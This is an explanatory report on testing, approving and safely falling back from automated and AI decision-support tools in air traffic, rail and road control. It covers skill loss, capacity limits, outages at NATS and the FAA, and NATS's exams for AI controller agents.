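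On the railway, skill loss matters most when the signalling fails. Signallers may then have to authorise trains past red signals by radio or phone, following rules they rarely use, and the interlocking may not protect the trains during those movements. Signallers who also set few routes by hand will be out of practice at both routine and emergency work.

### Which remedies work

Giving people back part of an automated task helps them catch the automation's errors, at least in the short term. In a 1996 experiment, Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Molloy had participants do a normally automated monitoring task by hand for ten minutes in the middle of a session. Afterwards, they detected more of the automation's failures than people who had relied on it throughout. The participants were not operators, and nobody knows how often a controller would need to work manually to get the same benefit.

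A centre could switch off advisories for part of each shift. Controllers would get better practice if this happened in heavy traffic, because solving two easy conflicts an hour in light traffic won't keep anyone prepared for a busy afternoon. However, the centre would then have to accept fewer flights.

Operators can safely practise handling heavy traffic in simulators, and there is good evidence for including faulty advice in the training. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid make mistakes in training later checked its advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. A total outage is easier to stage, but everyone knows at once that the tool has stopped, so the exercise trains operators to take over but doesn't train them to notice a plausible mistake.

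Having operators decide before they see the AI's advice reduces over-reliance. In a study of 199 people, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) found that designs that made people think first, such as this one, led them to follow wrong advice less often than designs that only added explanations. Participants tended to dislike the designs that worked best, so an operator might look for ways around them.

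The method also takes time. If forming a plan takes 20 seconds, doing it for all 200 recommendations in a shift would take 67 minutes and remove much of the reason for having the tool. Doing it for a random one in ten would take less than seven minutes. It would also give the centre a regular record of how often operators' plans differ from the tool's recommendations, and which were right.

Evidence is mixed on whether showing operators a tool's confidence helps them. John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter (2006) gave 30 pilots in a simulator an aid that diagnosed ice on the aircraft. Pilots who saw continually updated information on the aid's confidence stalled less often than those who knew only its overall reliability. But Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy (2020) found that confidence scores helped people judge when to trust an AI without making their final decisions more accurate. They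 suggested that people also need knowledge the AI lacks to improve on its answer when its confidence is low. Operators most need a warning when traffic is unlike anything the model was trained on, but the model can still report high confidence in a wrong answer then.

The strongest case is for regular manual work and for simulator sessions in which the tool gives wrong advice, because both exercise the skills and habits that fade. Asking operators to decide before they see the tool's advice is promising for dispatchers and flow managers, who have minutes rather than seconds to act. None of these remedies would help an operator who suddenly has more vehicles than one person can manage, and only a limit on traffic can prevent that situation.

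### More traffic than people can handle

Suppose a controller can safely handle 15 aircraft without a tool and 24 with it, and that each aircraft spends 12 minutes in the sector. With 24 aircraft in the sector, two enter and two leave every minute. If the tool fails then, the controller has nine more than they can safely handle. Even if no more entered, it would take four and a half minutes for the number to fall to 15.

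In practice, aircraft already on their way can't stop. If neighbouring sectors need ten minutes to hold or reroute them, two more arrive every minute during that time, and the overload lasts 14.5 minutes. If skill loss from years of using the tool has cut the number of aircraft a controller can handle unaided from 15 to 12, the controller starts with 12 too many and the overload lasts longer, at 16 minutes.

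| Limit with the tool | Number a controller can handle without it | Aircraft too many at the start | Length of overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 15 | 9 | 14.5 minutes |
| 24 | 12 | 12 | 16 minutes |
| 18 | 15 | 3 | 12 minutes |
| 15 | 15 | 0 | None |

A limit of 15 would make the takeover safe but give up all the extra capacity. A limit of 18 would keep a third of it but leave the controller with three more aircraft than they can handle without the tool, which might be manageable with a colleague's help. A centre can choose a sensible limit only if it has measured how many aircraft its present controllers can handle without the tool, because a figure from before the tool arrived may be too high.

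Losing a decision-support tool mostly causes delay on roads and railways, because vehicles there can stop. Traffic lights can fall back on fixed timings, but a dense rail timetable may take the rest of the day to restore.

### The UK failures of 2023 and 2026

On 28 August 2023, the UK's FPRSA-R system failed. It converts airlines' flight plans into the form that controllers' equipment needs, and does not give controllers advice. According to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), the plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris involved two places with the code DVL, one in North Dakota and one in France. The software confused them and calculated that the aircraft would leave UK airspace before entering it. It shut down to keep bad data from reaching controllers. The backup ran the same software, received the same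 plan and also shut down, all within about 20 seconds.

Staff then had to enter plans by hand. With seven terminals, they could process about 60 plans an hour, compared with a typical 800 for the software. The system had stored four hours of data, but the data became less accurate as flights changed routes and levels. NATS estimated that staff could keep up with the changes for only about two hours.

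The UK accepted at most 360 flights an hour from 11:00, 60 from 12:20 and 30 from 13:00. The limits applied only to flights still on the ground in Europe and nearby regions, so the staff concentrated on keeping the data for airborne flights correct. The system was working again by 14:32, but the last restrictions stayed until 18:03. The review found no safety incidents resulting directly from the failure and credited NATS's staff for that. NATS reported that about 75 per cent of the planned flights operated. The disruption still affected more than 700,000 people.

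Manual capacity had not always been so small relative to traffic. People did most of this work by hand in the late 1990s, and NATS largely automated it in 2004. By 2023 the newest version of the software had processed 15 million plans in five years without causing a delay. NATS had enough terminals and trained staff to correct the few plans the software rejected each day, but not enough to take over all its work.

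NATS told the reviewers that it would need about 200 more people to reach 80 per cent of the automated capacity by hand, and that their salaries would cost £10.75 million a year. The failure cost airlines, passengers and others an estimated £75 million to £100 million, so on cost alone the extra staff would make sense only if they could prevent a failure of this size at least once every seven to nine years. NATS also warned that so much typing would introduce more errors. The reviewers accepted that a full manual backup was not justified, which seems right, but recommended that NATS look for ways to keep more flights moving.

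The regulator declared this recommendation complete in June 2026 (Civil Aviation Authority, 2026). On 8 September that year, a different system failed. NATS (2026) found that a previously unknown software defect had corrupted flight data, and controllers at the London centre lost access to some of it. They could still see aircraft on radar and talk to pilots, but had to arrange handovers to neighbouring centres manually.

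Handing over a flight by hand is a simple task that controllers had practised, but doing it for every flight raised their workload and reduced the traffic the centre could handle. NATS therefore cut the traffic, handling 6,094 flights that day instead of about 8,000. The flight data system was back within three and a half hours, but the restrictions lasted into the evening, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NATS Air Traffic Control Failure Cost UK Economy £33m*.

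The regulator may have been right to close the recommendation, since nobody had expected NATS to handle normal traffic by hand. In both failures, the fallback kept flights safe by reducing capacity. Airlines and passengers bore most of the cost, so the centre has too little financial reason to pay for a better fallback.

### The US ground stop of November 2026

The nationwide ground stop on 13 November 2026 followed a telecommunications outage, according to Texas Public Radio's *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* (2026). Data connections became unstable at 17 of the 22 en-route centres at about 3:30 pm Eastern time, and flights did not resume until 8:15 pm.

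On 1 December FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford gave Congress the results of a preliminary analysis, which the agency was still evaluating. The analysis indicated that a technician for L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, was installing a router in Arkansas and didn't know that the main fibre line had a fault. He forced the installation through, which set off a flood of messages over the backup copper line, and these messages spread across the network, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*.

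L3Harris instead blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by the switch from copper to fibre, according to Hanson (2026) in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy and Cisco, which makes one of the routers, say the two types can work together if the contractor integrates them properly. The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop* also reports that Cisco said L3Harris prolonged the problem by detecting it late. An inspector general is investigating, so the official account may change.

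About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the ground stop began, according to Military Aerospace's *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*. Controllers brought them down with the radio frequencies and radar feeds that still worked. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* notes that the FAA stressed this was not a complete outage. In a complete outage, the controllers' skill would have made little difference, because controllers can't take over if they can't see aircraft or talk to pilots.

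The backup could not contain the fault in the UK in 2023, because the second computer ran the same software as the first, or in the US in 2026, because the copper line carried the flood of messages. A centre that relies on people as its last backup therefore needs to check that their radar, radio and phones don't depend on whatever has failed.

### Überlingen and the missing alert

The 2002 Überlingen collision happened at night, when few aircraft were flying, so a limit on traffic would not have prevented it. Technicians had taken the visual short-term conflict alert out of service, and an alert that is switched off looks the same as one that has found no conflict. The German investigators found that the instructions for the technicians' work did not tell controllers how it would affect their equipment.

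The centre had sensibly increased the minimum separation from 5 to 7 nautical miles during the work. But the lone controller had to cover two workstations. He was also busy with a delayed flight to Friedrichshafen and couldn't reach the airport by phone. An alert sounded at another workstation 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the room heard it.

Controllers in Karlsruhe saw a conflict alert about two minutes before the collision and repeatedly tried to phone Zurich, but couldn't get through. The controller in Zurich was working without several of the protections he would have had on a normal night, and nobody had added a second person to watch the traffic to make up for them. He had not lost his skills or become complacent about a tool.

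## Testing and approving a tool

A control centre needs to know how a tool fails, and how operators cope when it does, before using it on real traffic. Testing usually takes five steps, each closer to real working conditions than the one before.

| Step | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of past traffic | Whether the tool handles thousands of hours of known situations | How operators would respond to it |
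| Human-in-the-loop simulation | How operators and the tool perform together, including after staged failures | Whether people behave the same way on an ordinary shift |
| Shadow mode | Whether the tool copes with live data, and where it disagrees with operators | Whether its advice would have worked |
| Limited live use | How the tool affects real work within narrow limits | What happens in heavier or stranger traffic |
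| Full use with monitoring | Rare failures, and habits that take months to form | How well operators could still manage without it |

Developers often have to go back a step. If live use exposes a fault, the corrected version needs replay and simulation again.

### Replaying past traffic

A conflict detector is fairly easy to test on recorded traffic because it only monitors the traffic. An advisory tool is harder to test because if it recommends a turn for an aircraft that flew straight on in the recording, nobody knows exactly where that aircraft would have gone next, or what the controller would have told the other aircraft. From then on, the test depends on a simulation. A road tool that recommends a diversion has the same problem, because the recording can't show how many drivers would have taken it.

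Project Bluebird tests tools in a digital twin, a detailed computer copy of the airspace that NATS's London en-route centre controls. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) explains that the twin draws on records of more than 20 million flights since 2016. Testers choose which sectors to simulate. An AI agent or a person instructs the aircraft in those sectors, and the twin calculates how each one responds. Aircraft elsewhere follow their recorded paths. The twin simulates a single sector about 50 times faster than real time, so 12 hours of computing covers 25 days of traffic.

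The simulated aircraft must also be somewhat unpredictable, or an agent could learn to rely on every Boeing 737 descending in the same way. The twin varies aircraft speeds and climb rates to match the variation in past flights, and gives the agent a wind forecast but not the actual wind. In a week of traffic from July 2019, the twin's best estimate of how fast Boeing 737-800s descended was wrong by 566 feet a minute on average, compared with 1,009 for the industry's standard model. Even so, an error of 566 feet a minute lasting two minutes would put an aircraft more than 1,000 feet from its predicted height.

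A single accuracy figure would not show such differences. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford said in May 2026 that three companies had each built a digital twin of US airspace for SMART "at about a 96% confidence level", according to CAPA's *US FAA Administrator* (2026). That figure means little unless readers know what the companies predicted, how far ahead, and in what weather.

The Bluebird team is setting out the evidence for its twin in an assurance case, a tree of claims in which each claim lists its supporting evidence and assumptions. One branch concerns how realistically the twin reproduces 737-800 descents. Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) do not yet claim in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity of an AI-enabled Digital Twin* that the twin is good enough for its purpose. Their case covers the twin's realism, but the safety of any agent trained in it would need a separate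 argument.

### Measuring the operator and the tool together

Human-in-the-loop simulation is the only step at which testers can safely make the tool fail while operators are using it. Ideally, the same operators handle similar traffic with and without the tool, and the tool also runs alone. Testers can then see whether the operators and the tool perform better together than either does alone.

| Measure | How to obtain it | A common mistake |
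|---|---|---|
| Missed conflicts | Count those that neither the operator nor the tool dealt with in time | Crediting the tool with conflicts the operator had already solved |
| Wrong advice accepted | Plant some wrong advisories and count how many operators follow | Planting so many that operators become suspicious |
| Right advice refused | Ask experts to compare the refused advice with what the operator did instead | Counting a refusal as an error when both solutions were good |
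| Workload | Ask for a rating every few minutes, and record radio time and instructions | Averaging a frantic five minutes with a quiet hour |
| Awareness | Freeze the exercise, hide the screen and ask what will happen next | Asking only for facts, such as an aircraft's level |
| Recovery after failure | Stop or corrupt the tool without warning and time how long it takes to regain control | Telling operators beforehand that a failure is coming |

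The acceptance rate isn't in this table because very different performances can produce the same rate. Suppose two teams each receive 1,000 advisories, of which 950 are right and 50 are wrong:

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 895 | 855 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 5 | 45 |
| Total accepted | 900 (90%) | 900 (90%) |

Suppose Team A catches nine-tenths of the wrong advice, while Team B accepts nine-tenths of all advice, right or wrong. Team B would do equally well by refusing every tenth advisory without reading it. If a centre's acceptance rate rises after a software update, the rate alone can't show whether the advice has improved or the operators have stopped checking.

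Planted errors can test whether controllers notice a tool's mistakes, but only if the errors are rare enough to surprise people. A centre could give each of 30 controllers a full day's simulation with a single planted error, but this would take 30 days of controllers' time and provide only 30 results.

### What a test without failures can prove

If a tool fails with probability *p* in each trial, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that such a record leaves plausible at 95 per cent confidence, testers set this chance to 5 per cent:

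(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

When *n* is large, the answer is close to 3 ÷ *n*, a shortcut that statisticians call the rule of three.

| Trials, all without a failure | Failure rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

After 300 perfect trials, the true failure rate could still be almost 1 per cent. At that rate, a tool that gives 200 recommendations in a shift would get about two wrong. By the same arithmetic, if all 30 controllers catch their planted error, controllers in general might still miss up to 9.5 per cent of such errors.

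Even a large number of trials may not rule out regular errors at a busy airport. Amy, a system that combines radar and video to track aircraft around Heathrow, had been tested on more than 40,000 flights by November 2024 (Euronews, 2024). If it had made no errors in those tests, its error rate would probably be below one in 13,000 flights. But Heathrow handles nearly half a million flights a year, so the system could still make more than 30 errors annually.

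No test that involves people can run long enough to demonstrate a very low failure rate. Showing that a tool fails less than once in 10 million hours would take 30 million hours without a failure, or about 3,400 years of continuous simulation. A thousand computers, each simulating one sector at 50 times real speed, could do it in 25 days, but the simulation's inaccuracies would then probably matter more than the number of hours.

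The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the real job. Repeating one easy conflict 300 times shows little about any other conflict. If trial 200 reveals a fault and the developer corrects it, the 199 earlier successes count only for the old version.

### NATS's trainee exam for AI agents

NATS has also tested AI agents the way it tests trainee controllers. Trainees take a five-month basic course that includes about 30 practice exercises in a fictional sector called Medway. Carvell and colleagues recreated those exercises in the digital twin for the agents to practise on. They kept the final exam exercises hidden from the agents, as is done with trainees.

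Each agent controlled three half-hour exam exercises. An instructor watched every run, graded it on a four-point scale and wrote down the reasons. A separate assessor then read all the reports and gave a final grade of satisfactory or unsatisfactory in each area. A candidate has to be satisfactory in every area to pass.

The researchers simplified the exam for software. The agents sent instructions straight to the simulator instead of speaking on the radio. The terms for handing each flight to the next sector were fixed beforehand. Instructors did not grade communication or the human factors that matter for trainees, such as resilience after a mistake. Even a full pass would therefore have shown less about an agent than it does about a trainee.

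| Agent and exam date | Coordination | Planning | Controlling | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The written comments were probably more useful to the developers than the grades. In January, Hawk, the rule-based agent, failed to get some aircraft to the level agreed with the next sector, and its plans seemed short-term. The developers changed its rules so that it detected conflicts sooner and moved aircraft into position early. In August, every aircraft reached its agreed level. If the second exam used the same three exercises as the first, some of that improvement may be specific to those exercises.

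Computing speed also affected the January results. Richard Cannon, who leads the research at NATS, says in CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI* that the team had to limit how far ahead one agent planned so that it could keep up with the exam in real time. The agent then struggled with long-term planning and failed. Cannon blames a lack of processing power, which faster code or hardware could fix, rather than the agent's logic.

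Because the exam depends on instructors' judgment, the researchers checked whether instructors agreed with one another. In a separate test, at least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 half-hour scenarios, which mixed runs by human trainees with runs by agents. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that goes from 0 (none) to 1 (identical rankings), was 0.64. This was far higher than for randomly shuffled scores, and the instructors were as consistent about agents as about trainees. But 0.64 still leaves room for real disagreement, which is a good reason to have a second person review the grades. Agreement among instructors also doesn't show that a high score predicts safe control of live traffic.

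### Keeping aircraft apart and ensuring separation

Hawk never let two aircraft lose separation in the August exam. It still failed on safety because the assessor recorded six occasions when it had not ensured separation and one unsafe clearance that it made safe only by adding headings afterwards. Falcon had failed in January for a similar reason.

NATS teaches this distinction with the capped climb. A controller may let an aircraft climb through another's level because the two should pass 7 miles apart. If they do, separation is never lost, but the clearance did nothing to ensure it against a change in the wind or a late turn, so the assessor marks the clearance down.

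Counting poor clearances is also more informative in a short exam than counting losses of separation. Six poor clearances in 90 minutes is four an hour. If one in every hundred led to a loss of separation (an invented figure), a sector would have one loss about every 25 hours, and 94 per cent of 90-minute exams would show none. By the rule of three, three runs without a loss give almost no evidence of how often separation would be lost, but six poor clearances in those runs are clear evidence of a flaw.

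If an advisory tool had Hawk's weakness, the controller would have to remember to make a correction later each time they accepted a climb that needed one, perhaps while dealing with 15 other aircraft.

The exam results don't show the limits of what AI can do. Hawk follows rules that people wrote and Falcon searches for an efficient plan, so the exams didn't test an agent that had learned to control traffic by itself. In seven months, Hawk went from failing all four areas to failing one. Pepper and colleagues report that by January 2026 the project had developed five agents, some of which learn by trial and error.

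Language models need their own tests. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* used one language model to score others on seven aspects of controllers' work, and checked the scores against those of human experts. The models reliably sounded like controllers but did less well on operational content. These models improve quickly, so a result from August 2026 applies to the versions tested and is little guide to how later versions will perform.

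Working controllers may not approve of a tool even if it gets a satisfactory grade. Controllers who watched Hawk for Procter and colleagues could not understand why it kept steering an aircraft that could have resumed its own navigation, and called this "over controlling". College instructors judge whether a candidate meets the standard for a beginner, but experienced colleagues may expect more.

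### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the tool runs on live data, but its output has no effect on traffic. It has to handle late radar updates, missing flight plans and any other problems that arise, without stopping. Testers can also compare its output with the decisions of the operators on duty.

When the tool and the controller disagree in shadow mode, the disagreement doesn't show who was right. If the tool would have turned one aircraft and the controller turned the other, both solutions may have been safe. The simulated traffic then diverges from the real traffic, so after ten minutes the tool may be solving problems that exist only in its simulation. Shadow mode also can't reveal complacency, because nobody is relying on the tool.

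Testing a tool without showing its output to operators suits incident detectors better than planning tools. A road authority can run a new detector this way for a month, then compare its alerts with camera footage and its existing system. A railway can record what a planning tool would have recommended during each disruption, but it can only estimate the delay that would have resulted from following the recommendation.

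NATS and its partners planned a shadow trial for 2026. Karp and Iannotta explain in the magazine Aerospace America that an agent would receive live information about real flights and send its instructions to copies of those aircraft in the digital twin. The researchers would compare its performance with that of the controllers at the London centre in Swanwick. Data would flow out of the operations room but not into it. In earlier trials with recorded traffic, an agent had controlled the airspace between 20,000 and 30,000 feet over London while human controllers handled the sector above and commented on its work.

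The outcome of the live trial is unknown. In January 2026, Keane and colleagues still described the trial as an aim and the twin's ability to handle live data as under development. NATS's March update, *Award winning AI research for the future of UK airspace* (2026), does not mention a trial, and the project's November study describes only simulated exercises. The partners appear to have published no results by early December, so the trial may be late or may have taken place without a public report.

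### From limited use to full service

A limited live trial should restrict what can go wrong. A centre can start with one sector, quiet hours, a few types of advice and a second controller watching. It should decide in advance what would stop the trial, because a team that has spent years on a tool will be tempted to explain away poor early results. The hypothetical trial in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* follows this pattern. An agent recommends clearances in a single London sector, the controller can change or overrule any of them, and observers from the regulator are present.

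Operation Blue Skies, a trial with narrow limits, will use AI to decide where aircraft should avoid leaving heat-trapping condensation trails over the Atlantic. Controllers will arrange small changes of altitude through their normal channels on about 20 to 40 days in each of two winters from 2026, according to Britain's Aerospace Technology Institute (ATI). The trial tests advice about climate effects, which allows more time and more error than advice about keeping aircraft apart. The FAA similarly started SMART in the Washington area alone.

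A limited trial's main weakness is that it leaves out the conditions most likely to cause trouble. Success on quiet nights is poor evidence that a tool will work on a stormy Friday afternoon. The centre therefore has to widen the limits one at a time, adding busier hours before adding another sector, so that it can tell which change caused a problem.

The centre can collect enough hours of use to see rare failures only once the tool is in full service. It should record each recommendation, the software version, the operator's response and what happened next. Procter and Rouncefield (2026), in *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, recommend procedures for continuous monitoring and for learning from the results. They found that UK controllers check one tool against another when in doubt. The centre should also record any mismatches controllers find and any warnings they pass on to colleagues, because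 these may reveal a weakness before it causes an incident.

Monitoring can't fully replace tests with planted errors. Airport security systems can insert a false image of a weapon into a real luggage scan to check the screener's attention, then tell the screener it was a test. A centre can't safely test operators by suggesting a wrong turn for a real aircraft, so it has to keep bringing them back to the simulator, particularly after a major update.

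### How aviation authorities approve AI

European aviation had no finished rules specifically for AI in September 2026. EASA published its first proposal, on the trustworthiness of AI systems, on 10 November 2025. It responds to the EU AI Act and covers systems that assist people or work with them (levels 1 and 2 on EASA's scale). The public comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA had not answered the comments by 10 September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular parts of aviation.

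In June 2026 EASA also published a draft of its latest guidance, which adds level 3 systems and software that learns by trial and error. The guidance helps developers prepare, but it isn't yet a rule that a tool can be tested against.

Existing rules already apply to AI tools. An air navigation provider in the EU already has to assess the safety of any change to its operational systems and notify its national authority, which can decide to review the change before it takes effect. EASA also certifies some equipment, including equipment that controllers use to keep aircraft apart. Deciding what evidence is good enough is difficult. Pepper and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that regulators had issued broad principles for machine learning but no detailed standards for using it or digital twins in air traffic management. It is also unclear whether an agent and the digital twin used to train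 it should be approved separately or together.

EASA (2026) told a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that the evidence should match the risk and how heavily people rely on the system. It suggested that a tool used by an approved organisation may need no qualification of its own if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. Software that drafts a new route structure for engineers to check over several weeks could meet that condition. A controller who accepts a heading in five seconds could hardly have verified it fully, so an advisory tool should not get this exemption merely because a person clicks "accept".

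In the United States, the FAA both runs air traffic control and regulates it. Its operating branch assesses the risks of changes to its own systems, and a separate FAA office oversees that branch. The agency's 2024 roadmap for AI safety proposes introducing AI step by step, starting where the risk is low. It also distinguishes software that has finished learning before it enters service from software that continues to learn in use. Software that continues to learn is much harder to approve because it changes after it has been tested. The roadmap is a plan for developing methods and does not set criteria for approving a tool such as SMART.

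### Rail and road approval

European railways use a common procedure for significant changes, whether or not they involve AI. The company making the change identifies the hazards and shows that each risk is acceptable by following recognised standards, comparing the system with a similar one already in use, or estimating the risk directly. An independent body then assesses that work. The more safety depends on software, the stronger the evidence European standards require.

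A dispatcher's planning tool usually needs less demanding testing and approval because the interlocking still prevents conflicting routes. That reasoning weakens if operators also use the tool when the signalling has failed and staff are authorising trains past red signals. The assessment should cover this use separately.

Most control room software for road traffic needs no approval closely comparable to those in aviation or rail. The road authority normally sets the requirements in its contract and decides whether the supplier has met them. In the United States, technology projects that use federal highway money must go through a systems engineering analysis, which includes defining requirements and planning tests. In the EU, the AI Act's duties for high-risk road systems do not apply until December 2027. How well a tool is checked therefore depends largely on whether the road authority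 asks for good evidence, such as detection rates on its own roads at night, and has the expertise to judge it.

### What a regulator would ask about the operator

EASA told the conference that simply placing a person "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests asking how the system handles alerts, explanations, overrides and training, and whether the operator's role is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions. For an advisory tool, a centre could answer with this evidence:

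- the time an operator has to check each recommendation in heavy traffic, and everything else they must do in that time
- the share of wrong recommendations that ordinary staff caught in simulation, as well as the share that the project's volunteers caught
- how quickly operators regained control after an unannounced failure, and the most traffic they can now handle without the tool
- what operators learn about the tool's known weaknesses, and how they hear about new ones after an update
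- how often operators overrule the tool, whether managers discourage it, and who can withdraw the tool from service.

Depending on the answers, a regulator may also have to reconsider its rules about people. Procter and Rouncefield note that UK controllers must spend at least 14 hours a month controlling traffic to keep their qualification for a sector. If an agent controls the sector and a person supervises it, the regulator has to decide whether those hours count. If they do, a controller could stay qualified for years without giving instructions to any aircraft.
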